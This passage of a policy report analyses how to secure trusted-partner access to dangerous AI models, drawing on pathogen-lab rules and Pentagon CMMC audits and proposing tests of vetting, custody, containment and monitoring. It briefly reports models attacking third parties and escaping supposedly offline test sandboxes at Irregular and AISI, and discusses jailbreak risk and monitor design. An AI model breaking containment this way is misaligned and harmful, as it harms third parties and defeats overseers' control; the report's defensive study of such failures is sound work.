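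Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggest controls that could give sensitive data some of the protection that a laboratory's walls give pathogens. They would divide data into five levels and leave most of it completely open. For the rest, they suggest physical security keys, download limits, and software that detects unusual behaviour. A log-in from an unexpected country might mean the account has been stolen, and a surge of downloads just before a scientist leaves a job might mean the scientist is taking the data.

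For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments, where scientists run their programs on the data and can take away only checked results. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. The same arrangement would suit dangerous models, because someone who stole a log-in could use the model temporarily but couldn't keep a copy. It would not stop an approved scientist from remembering a harmful result or writing it down.

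Controlling the data could also limit what people do with models they have already downloaded. When developers left certain virus data out of the training of two biological models, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of Bloomfield's colleagues then trained one model further on such data, and its performance improved. Withholding data works only if outsiders can't get it elsewhere, so Bloomfield and colleagues focus on data that scientists have not yet produced or published.

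Vetting on the scale of the Select Agent Program would be feasible for the most restricted AI models. The programme covers 8,902 people, more than the 5,000 who would have access if 200 organisations filled all their places in Anthropic's highest tier. The time vetting takes is a bigger obstacle. One of the seven institutions that joined the programme in 2024 had applied in 2019. With a delay that long, a partner would get access to an AI model long after its head start had ended. Developers could avoid some of this delay by approving an institution once for several models and repeating the checks every few years.

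The duty to report would be easier to copy. Pathogen laboratories have to report a missing sample even if they find it again, and the government publishes the total. An AI developer could require partners to report every lost security key, shared account and unexplained log-in. Each year, the developer could publish the number of these incidents alongside the number of partners.

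## Auditing the whole vendor chain: defence contractors and proposals for AI

Vetting can show who a partner is, but finding out whether the partner and its suppliers can keep other people out requires a security audit. The US Defense Department has tried for years to check its suppliers' security through a programme called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In July 2026 it suspended the most demanding part, certification by outside assessors, mainly because of the cost. Audits could be more practical for AI developers, which have far fewer partners to check, but most current plans for auditing AI cover the developers and leave out their partners and suppliers.

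### Why the Pentagon stopped relying on contractors' word

About 200,000 private companies supply the US Department of Defense, and roughly three-quarters of them are small. Many hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as engineering drawings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reports in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that contractors have had to meet 110 security requirements for such information since 2016. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet them. The following year the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to confirm that companies were doing what their contracts already required.

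A recent legal case suggests that such a gap can last for years. In November 2026 two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had billed the government while knowing that their security fell short. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations covering January 2018 to October 2024. For much of that time, the companies allegedly lacked the required written plans describing their systems and how they protected them. They also allegedly submitted inaccurate assessments of their security and stored sensitive documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met government standards.

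The companies settled these allegations, and the government did not identify any resulting breach. But if the allegations are true, the companies' own assessments wrongly reassured the government for years.

### Three levels of checking

CMMC matches the strictness of the check to the sensitivity of the information. GAO describes the levels as follows:

| Level | What the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
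|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical information of this kind | The same 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

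At Levels 2 and 3 the company must also confirm each year that it still meets the requirements. The 110 requirements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that writes technical standards. They include controlling access to files and responding to incidents. Officials decide which level a contract needs, and a company must have reached that level to win it.

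The outside firms also need accreditation from a private organisation, The Cyber AB, and the department's own assessors examine each applicant's computer systems. This precaution is sensible because an assessor's files describe the weaknesses of every company it has visited.

### How the duties pass down the chain

A standard contract clause requires defence contractors to protect information, report cyber incidents, preserve copies of affected systems and pass these duties on to certain subcontractors, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*. Contractors are also responsible for their choice of cloud provider, as the case against ILC shows.

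Security requirements can reach very small businesses. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports on a November congressional hearing where Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, described sending engineering drawings to heat-treatment workshops. A workshop needs the drawing to do its job, and the manufacturer can't easily remove the sensitive parts. If the workshop can't afford the required security, the manufacturer may lose it as a supplier.

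Large contractors can keep requiring security measures from their subcontractors even when the government relaxes its rules. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey taken after the suspension of Phase 2, the stage that would have made outside certification widespread. Only 23.3 percent of main contractors were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and another 39.5 percent were undecided. Redspin, a firm that does CMMC assessments, ran the survey, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most. But the result suggests that an AI developer could write security duties into its contracts with partners, and require them to do the same with their suppliers, without waiting for a law.

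However, the duties passed down through these contracts don't apply to the maintainers of free software components, who usually have no contract with the companies that install their software and never see the sensitive information. A flaw in one component could still expose everyone who uses it.

### The rollout stops

The department originally planned to phase in CMMC, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, with self-assessments from November 2025, outside certification at Level 2 from 10 November 2026, Level 3 in 2027 and the full programme in 2028. On 13 July the department announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending Phase 2 immediately and keeping the self-assessments. A September memo told officials to remove outside assessments from contracts that already required them.

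Phase 2 was still on hold at the time of the November hearing. Meanwhile, the department checks contractors through self-assessments and some government-led inspections. For most companies, this is close to the arrangement the inspector general found inadequate in 2019, although a company that misreports its security could face a case like the one against ILC.

The programme had been delayed before. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* reports that the Biden administration reviewed the original programme in 2021, cut its five levels to three and then spent about three years writing the regulations. A task force has now suggested further changes, including clearer guidance for assessors and credit for work companies have done under other security standards. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, the task force also discussed restarting a narrower version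 of Phase 2, but by the end of October the department had approved none of this.

### What the checks cost

The department's main reason for the suspension was that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. It had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Companies also have to prepare for the assessment and fix whatever falls short. Lyndon Lattie told the November hearing that his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for all of this, or almost $40,000 per person. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) mentions an estimated cost of more than $7 billion for small businesses as a whole.

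Much of this money would pay for security rather than for checking it. Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, summarises a Federal News Network investigation into 997 comments submitted to the department at its request. Respondents often complained about the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and some also complained about assessors' fees. But contractors handling sensitive information have had to meet the underlying requirements for years, and an honest self-assessment would have shown them the same unfinished work. The suspension therefore saves companies the assessor's fee, but they can avoid the other costs only by continuing to fall short of their contracts.

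Even contractors willing to pay might have waited a long time. Shortly before the suspension, only 1,042 of about 76,598 companies that needed Level 2 certification had it, according to Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* counted roughly 97 authorised assessment firms. To assess every company once in three years, each firm would have to complete about 260 assessments a year, or five a week. Infonaligy and Continuum GRC are vendors writing about an approaching deadline, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But GAO, the government's auditor, also raised concerns, finding in March that the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials could waive the requirement, but frequent waivers would leave many contractors unassessed.

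### Whether certification prevents breaches

Defence contracts have never generally required outside certification, so nobody can compare the number of breaches before and after such a requirement. Comparing the 1,042 certified companies with the others would be misleading, because companies that volunteer early probably had better security to begin with.

In Redspin's survey, three-quarters of respondents saw some value in Level 2 certification beyond winning contracts, and 58.3 percent of those said it improved their security. Many contractors therefore see it as more than paperwork, but their opinions don't show whether it reduced break-ins. The stronger argument for outside checks is that contractors did not meet the requirements when left to themselves. If the requirements are useful, a check that makes companies meet them should be too. How useful is unknown, and depends on whether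 attackers get in through weaknesses that the requirements cover.

### What an AI equivalent would cover

CMMC's most useful idea for AI is that the duty to protect information extends from contractors to their subcontractors. For a restricted model, the duty should apply to anyone who can use the model, create or store a log-in for it, or run software that handles those log-ins. The failures of 2026 indicate what an auditor should check.

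| Part of the chain | What an auditor would check | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Which of their staff can reach a model, from which computers and until when | Outsiders used a contractor's access to Mythos Preview |
| Software components | Which components can read access keys, and whether each partner installs fixed versions | Tampered versions of LiteLLM collected keys |
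| Evaluation environments | What a model can connect to, tested before each exercise | Irregular's supposedly offline tests had internet access |
| Log-in systems | Whether someone cancels a leaked key, and how quickly | LiteLLM left a leaked administrator's key active |

Auditing the users of software components would be more practical than auditing the makers, because no developer can inspect every free tool that its partners install. An auditor can check whether a partner keeps its model keys away from its build tools and whether it accepts new versions automatically. These checks would limit the damage from a malicious component even if nobody had heard of it before.

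To audit an evaluation environment, the auditor would have to try to reach outside systems from the test machine, and someone would have to repeat the attempt whenever the set-up changed. Anthropic's August rules already include verifying the sandbox before every evaluation, so an auditor could check whether testers do this.

### One row of the Access–Risk Matrix

The most detailed framework for deciding what to check comes from RUSI. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers the risks of a developer giving an outside evaluator access to a closed model. The researchers consulted 39 experts, mostly in workshops, with funding from Google. Their Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each type of access, from sending a model requests to changing its weights, and a column for each risk. A high rating means an attack would be much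 harder without that type of access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only a little or indirectly.

Most trusted partners use a model by sending requests and reading the answers, so the row for that kind of access is the most relevant to them. The table below gives that row's ratings and one of the controls that Hurel and colleagues suggest for each risk.

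| Risk | Rating | How it could happen | A suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone trains a copy on large numbers of the model's answers | Log sessions and review them |
| Capability reconstruction (learning how to build a similar model) | Low | Someone works out what the model can do by probing it | Look for suspicious patterns of requests |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | | |
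| Jailbreak | High | A user studies which requests the model refuses | Limit how long testers may attack the safeguards |
| Weaponisation | Medium | A working jailbreak spreads | Require testers to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Low | A tester reveals a weakness in the safeguards by mistake | Require testers to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Log-ins leak, or evaluators share them | Use physical security keys |
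| Access persistence | Medium | Access continues after the work has ended | Make log-ins expire automatically |

To apply this to a new tester, a developer would start with the high rating and agree with the tester on when it may attack the safeguards and how it will report its findings. The developer would then issue physical keys that stop working when the contract ends. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that every evaluator undergo a security assessment before it gets access, a requirement that would apply to partners directly. They assign each control to the developer, alone or jointly with the evaluator. They assign none to the evaluator's own suppliers, so the assessment would have to cover those suppliers as well.

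The row fits Glasswing's partners less well. Anthropic let their requests through even when its classifiers flagged them, so partners had much less need for jailbreaks. But a stolen log-in is worth more if the model behind it has fewer safeguards. The ratings depend on the type of access, not on how dangerous the model is, so credential compromise is rated medium for both a harmless chatbot and Mythos 5. A developer adapting the row for cyber partners should probably raise that rating to high.

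Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. They focus on human attackers and human mistakes, and mostly set aside cases in which the model itself misbehaves. The framework appeared in May, two months before Anthropic discovered the incidents at Irregular. A tester who followed it could still have had the same accident.

### Plans for outside auditors

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes two bills drafted by members of Congress. Both would have the government license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies' safety claims and procedures. Under one of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton points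 out that neither bill requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block it. Sexton also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, but the auditors would examine the developers and not those defenders.

Two developers have arranged for outside assessors to work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors study the developer, so one with an employee's access might notice that a contractor has more access than it needs,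 but would still have to visit the contractor to learn how well it protects that access.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September, has the nearest deadline. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to set up in-house safety teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the models' safety. They are also due to announce by then how they will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

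| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Covers partners? | Covers suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment in Hurel and colleagues' framework | Proposed | Yes, if they are evaluators | Not explicitly |
| Independent verification organisations | Proposed in two bills | No | No |
| Embedded assessors | At work at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Due by 31 December | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

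The accord's controls on unexpected access could have helped with the containment failures at Irregular and AISI if the companies had also applied them to models that outsiders were testing. But the April leak had little to do with how the model behaved, and the auditors' stated task is to monitor the safety of models. They could therefore truthfully report that a model was safe while unauthorized people were using it through a contractor's account.

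### A single visit, and who pays for it

Audits can miss weaknesses that come and go between visits. In LiteLLM's second compromise, the leaked administrator's key was valid for 136 days before an attacker used it. An assessor visiting on one random day in a three-year cycle would have had about a 12 percent chance of arriving during that period, and would still have had to find the key. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments at a single point in time.

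Automated checks can cover the time between an assessor's visits. A developer can see every day whether a partner's log-ins come from registered computers and how many keys are more than a week old. An assessor is more useful for checking things that change slowly and that the developer can't see, such as whether the partner has told its staff to report a lost laptop or whether a supplier keeps spare copies of a key.

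Auditors also depend on income from the companies they audit. Defence contractors pay their own assessors, AI developers would pay the verification organisations, and the accord's signatories will hire their own auditors. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Sexton warns that badly designed verification organisations could become rubber stamps for the industry. The Cyber AB, which as the accreditor has an interest in keeping outside assessments, defends CMMC's market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy", but agrees that the programme should cut unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork.

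The AI developer could weaken this conflict of interest for trusted partners simply by choosing the assessor and billing the partner. The assessor's next job would then depend on the developer. For audits of the developers themselves, a regulator would have to choose the assessor.

### Certificates that prove less than they seem to

Even an accurate CMMC certificate may be nearly irrelevant to an AI developer, because it concerns the systems that handle particular government information, and a company may keep its AI access keys somewhere else. Before accepting the certificate as proof of good security, the developer would need to ask which systems the assessor had examined and whether the keys were on them.

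Self-assessments are weaker still, because a company can misjudge its own security without meaning to deceive anyone. *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms* (Heckmann, 2026) reports that in June consultants described many contractors as overconfident and unprepared for Phase 2. Consultants have a financial interest in clients being worried, but the 2019 inspection also found companies falling short. Anthropic's highest tier currently relies on applicants to vouch for most of their own controls, much as the Pentagon did before CMMC. However, Anthropic can check some of those controls through its own software, whereas the Pentagon had no such view of its contractors' networks.

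Strict audits can also do harm by excluding defenders who can't afford them. A rural water utility might fail an assessment that a bank passes easily, even though the utility needs at least as much help finding flaws. Hurel and colleagues worry about a similar effect on independent evaluators, since developers that restrict access too tightly lose the outside testing that could show a model is dangerous.

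### Why vetting and audits work better together

Vetting and audits detect different faults. Suppose 200 organisations apply for access to a model. Two are criminal fronts with excellent security, and 30 are honest but careless. Even if done perfectly, an audit alone would admit both fronts and vetting alone would admit all 30 careless applicants. A developer that uses both can turn away the fronts and tell the careless applicants what to fix.

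The cost would be manageable for the partners themselves. Assessing all 200 Glasswing organisations at the top of the Pentagon's price range would cost about $24 million every three years. Anthropic promised its partners more than four times that amount in free usage. Repairs would cost extra, but many of the large technology companies and banks among the partners have presumably made most of them already.

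Suppliers are the harder problem. If each partner had ten suppliers that could affect its access, and no two partners shared any, the 2,000 additional assessments would cost about $236 million. Shared suppliers would lower that cost, because one assessment could serve several partners. A failure at a shared supplier would also do the most damage, so it would make sense to audit those suppliers first. The developer could identify them by comparing the partners' supplier lists.

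Audits also take time, and Glasswing's head start lasted between three and 30 weeks. If a developer began a long assessment only after finishing a model, its partners would get little head start. It could instead vet and audit organisations in advance, then give them access to each new model after a short check for changes. An organisation that had been vetted but not yet audited could start with limited access. For example, it could have its code scanned but not ask the model for exploits.

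Partners could also reduce the number of systems that need an audit. At the November hearing, Lattie and another business owner suggested secure online workspaces where small suppliers could use sensitive information without building their own protected systems. An AI developer could offer its partners' contractors a similar workspace that holds the keys and records each session. The assessor would then examine one workspace in depth instead of hundreds of small companies' networks. But a breach of that workspace would expose all its users at once, so it would need stronger protection than any of those companies could provide alone.

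## What the cases have in common, and what evidence would test the claim

The table below compares seven cases against the five conditions. "Held" means someone looked closely and found the condition met. "Failed" means there is public evidence of a failure. A dash marks a condition that does not apply, and "unknown" covers everything else.

| Case | Selection | Custody | Containment | Detection and revocation | Head start |
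|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, including the April leak | Unknown | Failed | Unknown | Failed | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Irregular's tests | Held | Held | Failed | Failed | – |
| AISI's tests | Held | Held | Failed | Held | – |
| The US government's list | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pathogen laboratories, including the 2001 letters | Probably failed | Unknown | Failed | Failed | – |
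| Defence contractors | – | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |

Some of these marks are debatable. AISI's staff ended the runs within an hour of an alert, but by then the models had been active for up to three days. Anthropic cut off the April intruders before they did any known harm, but apparently only because journalists had found them. Many defence contractors fell short of their security requirements, which makes a break-in more likely but doesn't show that one happened.

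Sixteen of the 29 marks are "unknown". All five "held" marks belong to Irregular and AISI, whose work was closely examined after models attacked third parties during their tests. No outsider has examined an ordinary partner that closely, so the best evidence that selection and custody can work comes from two organisations whose tests went wrong in other ways.

Nobody has publicly identified a vetted partner that deliberately used an AI model to do harm. The known AI failures were in custody, containment and detection, which vetting mostly does not cover. Outsiders found many of the failures first. Journalists apparently alerted Anthropic to the April leak, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered the Irregular incidents, and a customer discovered that Dugway's supposedly dead anthrax was alive.

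### Failures become public and quiet successes do not

The table can't show how often trusted-partner access fails, because a partner usually attracts attention only when something goes wrong. Irregular and AISI are in it because of their incidents, while other approved testers may have worked for years without trouble. Criminals who decide not to apply and attacks that a partner's patch prevented also leave no public trace.

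But many failures also stay hidden, at least for a while. The security company Mandiant investigates break-ins for its clients. In its 2025 cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The April group also reportedly used Mythos Preview for 14 days. The medians don't include intrusions that nobody ever found.

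Victims then take time to go public. Black Kite (2026), which sells assessments of vendors' security, studied breaches that spread from one organisation to others in 2025. The median delay before disclosure was 73 days, according to BriefGlance's *Third-Party Breach Report Reveals Growing Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*. If AI partners take as long, the public would not yet know about most breaches that began after late September 2026.

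The public record therefore leaves out both successes and failures, and without more data nobody can tell which omission matters more.

### What a year without a breach would show

If each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is about 40 percent with 50 partners and 87 percent with 200.

By the same calculation, a year without a compromise is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 200 partners go a year without one. If the true annual rate were 1.5 percent, there would have been a 95 percent chance of at least one compromise. The clean year therefore rules out rates above about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not lower rates. The programme could still average almost three compromises a year.

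| Partner-years without a compromise | Time needed with 200 partners | Rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 months | Above 5.8% |
| 200 | 1 year | Above 1.5% |
| 600 | 3 years | Above 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 15 years | Above 0.1% |

These limits assume that somebody notices every compromise. If half of all compromises stay hidden, a year with none detected among 200 partners rules out only rates above about 3 percent.

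By early December 2026, Glasswing's partners had held access for roughly 100 partner-years, if membership stayed near 200 after June. Nobody has reported that a partner lost control of the model. If none did, that would rule out annual rates above about 3 percent per partner. The April leak came through Anthropic's contractor, so strictly it does not belong in a count of partner failures. Including it would give an annual rate of 1 percent, but one event is so little evidence that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6 percent.

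Breach rates among leading US federal contractors suggest that 1 percent is not a pessimistic assumption. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, found that 35 percent of these contractors had suffered publicly reported breaches. Even if those breaches were spread over ten years, about 4 percent of contractors would have had a first breach each year. However, most breaches of a large company would not expose its access to an AI model.

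### Shared suppliers and third-party breaches

Shared suppliers make a clean year even less informative. If the whole risk to 200 partners came from one supplier, a clean year would show only that this supplier had escaped compromise once. That single observation would rule out only annual compromise rates above 95 percent. If the partners fell into ten groups, each with a different supplier, a clean year would rule out rates above about 26 percent. A developer that doesn't know which suppliers its partners share can't tell how much evidence a clean year provides.

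Real breaches spread in this way. DomainTools (2025) mentions the attacks on customers of the cloud-data company Snowflake, which affected about 165 organisations. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) describes how attackers stole access tokens belonging to a sales application, Salesloft Drift, and used them to take its customers' data from the Salesforce platform. Black Kite counted 136 major incidents in 2025 that hit 719 named companies, about five per incident, and estimated that another 26,000 companies were affected but not named.

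Estimates of how often breaches involve a third party vary widely. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of breaches. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts the share at 48 percent. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives 30 percent for a year earlier and 15 percent for the year before that. But Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives only 5 percent. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant's figure for intrusions into cloud systems is 17 percent.

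| Source | What it counted | Share involving a third party |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityScorecard | Publicly reported breaches of leading US federal contractors | 58% |
| Verizon | Breaches in which a vendor or its software played a part | 48% |
| Mandiant | Cloud intrusions that began with a third-party compromise | 17% |
| Mandiant | All intrusions that began with one, where the entry route was identified | 5% |

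Much of the difference comes from definitions. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon counts breaches through flaws in a vendor's product as third-party breaches, even though the victim controlled the machine and could perhaps have patched it. It also counts breaches involving vendors that store a victim's data or connect to its network. Mandiant counts a third-party compromise only if the attacker broke into one organisation's accounts or systems and used them to reach another. It puts tampered software, such as the malicious LiteLLM versions, in a separate category.

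Verizon's definition is too broad for trusted-partner access because it counts unpatched firewalls, which are mainly the partner's own failure and could be found by auditing the partner alone. Mandiant's is too narrow because it leaves out tampered software, one of the main dangers to access keys. The right figure is probably between the two, which is still high enough to make suppliers a regular part of the problem. All four figures describe breaches from before Mythos Preview existed.

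Verizon traced many third-party breaches to ordinary weaknesses, such as poor log-in protection, old credentials and accounts with more permissions than they needed. Only 23 percent of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or faulty log-in protection on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems found with weak passwords and excessive permissions took nearly eight months.

### Selection: undercover applicants

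A developer can test its vetting by sending in applicants who should fail. GAO, the US government's auditor, has published three rounds of undercover tests of this kind for radioactive materials, which hospitals and builders use but terrorists could spread with explosives in a "dirty bomb". A company needs a licence to hold the more dangerous quantities, either from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that runs its own licensing.

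| Published | What GAO tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two invented companies applied for licences | One received a licence, and GAO withdrew the other application when officials planned a visit |
| 2016 | Three invented companies applied for licences | One received a licence, and officials turned down two after visiting |
| 2022 | Shell companies tried to buy material with forged licences | Two orders succeeded, and a third failed because the forgery was recognised |

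*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes GAO's first test, in which a company that existed only on paper got a real licence from NRC in about four weeks. Examiners had screening criteria, but they could skip the extra checks if nothing looked suspicious. GAO abandoned its other application, made to a state, because officials there always visited new applicants. NRC suspended its licensing programme as soon as it learned the test's result.

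By the time of GAO's second test, officials were supposed to visit every unknown applicant. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that investigators rented empty premises and did not try to make them look like a working business. In two cases the visiting official asked enough questions to stop the application, but in the third the official accepted GAO's assurances. Reading the rule that required visits would not have shown which officials would stop the application.

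The third test targeted the sellers instead of the regulator. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) found that sellers did not have to check with the regulator that a buyer's licence for this quantity was real. GAO refused the deliveries, and the material was returned safely. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* stresses that the public was never in danger. GAO recommended that sellers verify licences and that NRC make them harder to forge, but both recommendations were still open in March 2026.

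These tests were good at finding weaknesses but could not measure how common they were. If one of three invented companies gets in, the true admission rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. If an auditor instead sent 60 invented applicants to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for most verified defenders, and none got in, the rate for such applicants would probably be below 5 percent. If several got in, that would be evidence against the claim that the checks select trustworthy users.

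The highest tiers would need a different test, because a power company with thousands of customers is hard to invent. A real organisation could apply with a planted fault, such as an undeclared owner. Even one approval should count as evidence against the selection process at these tiers, since a single bad partner could do serious harm with the least restricted models. Senior managers would have to agree to the test without telling the staff who review applications.

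The testers should prepare using only public information, as GAO did in 2007. Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reports the panel's finding that GAO had used NRC's published guidance to learn every step the agency would take. The panel wanted NRC to consider removing information that would help malicious applicants. The same test would show whether Anthropic's October criteria help dishonest applicants, and whether that problem outweighs the benefit to honest ones.

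Undercover applicants test whether staff can spot a false identity or a lie, but not whether they can spot a real scientist or engineer who later turns dangerous, as the FBI believes Ivins did.

### Custody: authorised break-ins

To test whether partners and suppliers can keep access secure, a developer could hire specialists to attack them with their consent. The developer would choose the targets at random, because the most secure organisations would probably be overrepresented among volunteers. It would give the chosen organisations decoy log-ins that look real but open only a harmless model, and the specialists would try to obtain one within a fixed time.

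The time limit matters because good specialists can eventually break into almost any company. By assigning two people to each target for two weeks, a developer could estimate how many partners and suppliers a moderately capable attacker could break into. If 40 such exercises produced no decoy log-in, the success rate would probably be below about 7 percent. If one in ten succeeded, anyone with the same skills could break into about 20 partners in a programme of 200, which would be strong evidence that giving dangerous capabilities only to trusted partners does not keep them safe.

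The test should report results for contractors separately from results for partners. If the specialists usually failed against partners but succeeded against their contractors, vetting more partners would not solve the problem, and the developer should spend the money on the contractors instead.

A developer can test a partner's defenses by installing a harmless altered component in a sealed copy of the partner's build system and checking whether it can read a decoy key. If it can, a malicious component could probably read the real key. This test avoids attacking public projects such as LiteLLM, which would require permission that the developer can't get from the author of every free component.

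In one more exercise, based on GAO's third test, someone would falsely claim to be an approved customer of a cloud company that resells the model. The claim should fail if the cloud company has to confirm it with the developer, as Amazon does for OpenAI's Daybreak models.

### Containment: monitored trials

A test of containment has to check the partner's barriers as well as the model. The sandbox check that Anthropic now asks testers to make before each evaluation would be enough to test the barriers. A partner fails the test if its barriers fail that check, even if the model would have behaved perfectly.

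Testing the model takes much more data. Irregular found attacks on real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without such an attack. A partner that did 100 runs a month would need 25 years. A developer could pool results from many partners, but it would need a complete list of their runs, perhaps from billing records, to avoid a gap like the one in Anthropic's first search.

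A quicker method is to give the model tasks that tend to provoke bad behaviour, such as an exercise whose target has disappeared. Any address outside the exercise would lead to a copy that the tester controls, and staff would watch as they do in ordinary work. The test would count against the partner's containment if the model reached one of these copies before the monitors stopped it. If the monitors stopped every attempt, containment would have worked even though the model had misbehaved.

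A simulated trial tests the monitors better than it tests the model, because models may behave differently in a simulation. Testers can test the monitors alone by replacing the model with a program that always attempts the forbidden action.

### Detection and revocation: planted misuse

Testers would misuse real partner accounts in harmless ways, without telling the monitoring staff when. Some sessions should contain suspicious requests, such as one for an exploit against a system outside the partner's declared work. Others should contain innocent requests, such as building a website, from an unregistered computer, because the April group reportedly avoided attention that way.

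The developer would record how long staff took to notice each planted session and close the account. If staff caught all 30 sessions, they would probably miss less than 10 percent of such sessions in general. They would also have to act quickly, because Mythos Preview could write a working exploit overnight. The 14 days that companies typically take to discover intruders would be far too long. A median time of more than a day to close an account, or several missed sessions, would count against this condition.

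Closing one account may not be enough. Kutscher reports that the median time between a first break-in and the handover of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A test should therefore include a thief who immediately shares access with others and check whether the developer finds every session.

The developer should also run a timed drill of a mass cut-off. Staff would be told that a component used by 50 partners had been compromised, and would have to find those partners, replace their keys and restore access for the safe ones. A developer that took days to find the partners would have failed, even if it could close any single account in seconds.

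Log retention also needs testing. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days and discovers a spy on day 122, the median for espionage, would see only the last month of activity. It might never learn how the spy got in or what the model did in the first three months. Kutscher recommends keeping network logs well beyond 90 days for this reason. Longer retention makes the privacy problem worse, so a developer might delete the conversations sooner and keep only the record of who logged in from where.

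A monitor that suspends every penetration tester would pass the planted tests but make the programme useless. The developer should also count how many legitimate sessions the monitor interrupts over the same period.

### Head start: patches and the spread of similar models

The head start is long enough if most of the important flaws are fixed on users' machines before attackers have a similar model. The published evidence on patching is discouraging, though incomplete. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches for the same date. A fair test would need one agreed definition of a fixed flaw.

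On Anthropic's more favourable figures, maintainers patched 532 flaws between 22 May and 2 November, while Anthropic sent them 3,491 new reports, so the backlog grew by more than five reports for each flaw they patched. Some of these reports were wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

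Organisations are also slow to install patches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's study covers November 2024 to October 2025, before these models existed. If organisations are this slow to fix flaws that attackers are already using, they will probably be no faster with flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

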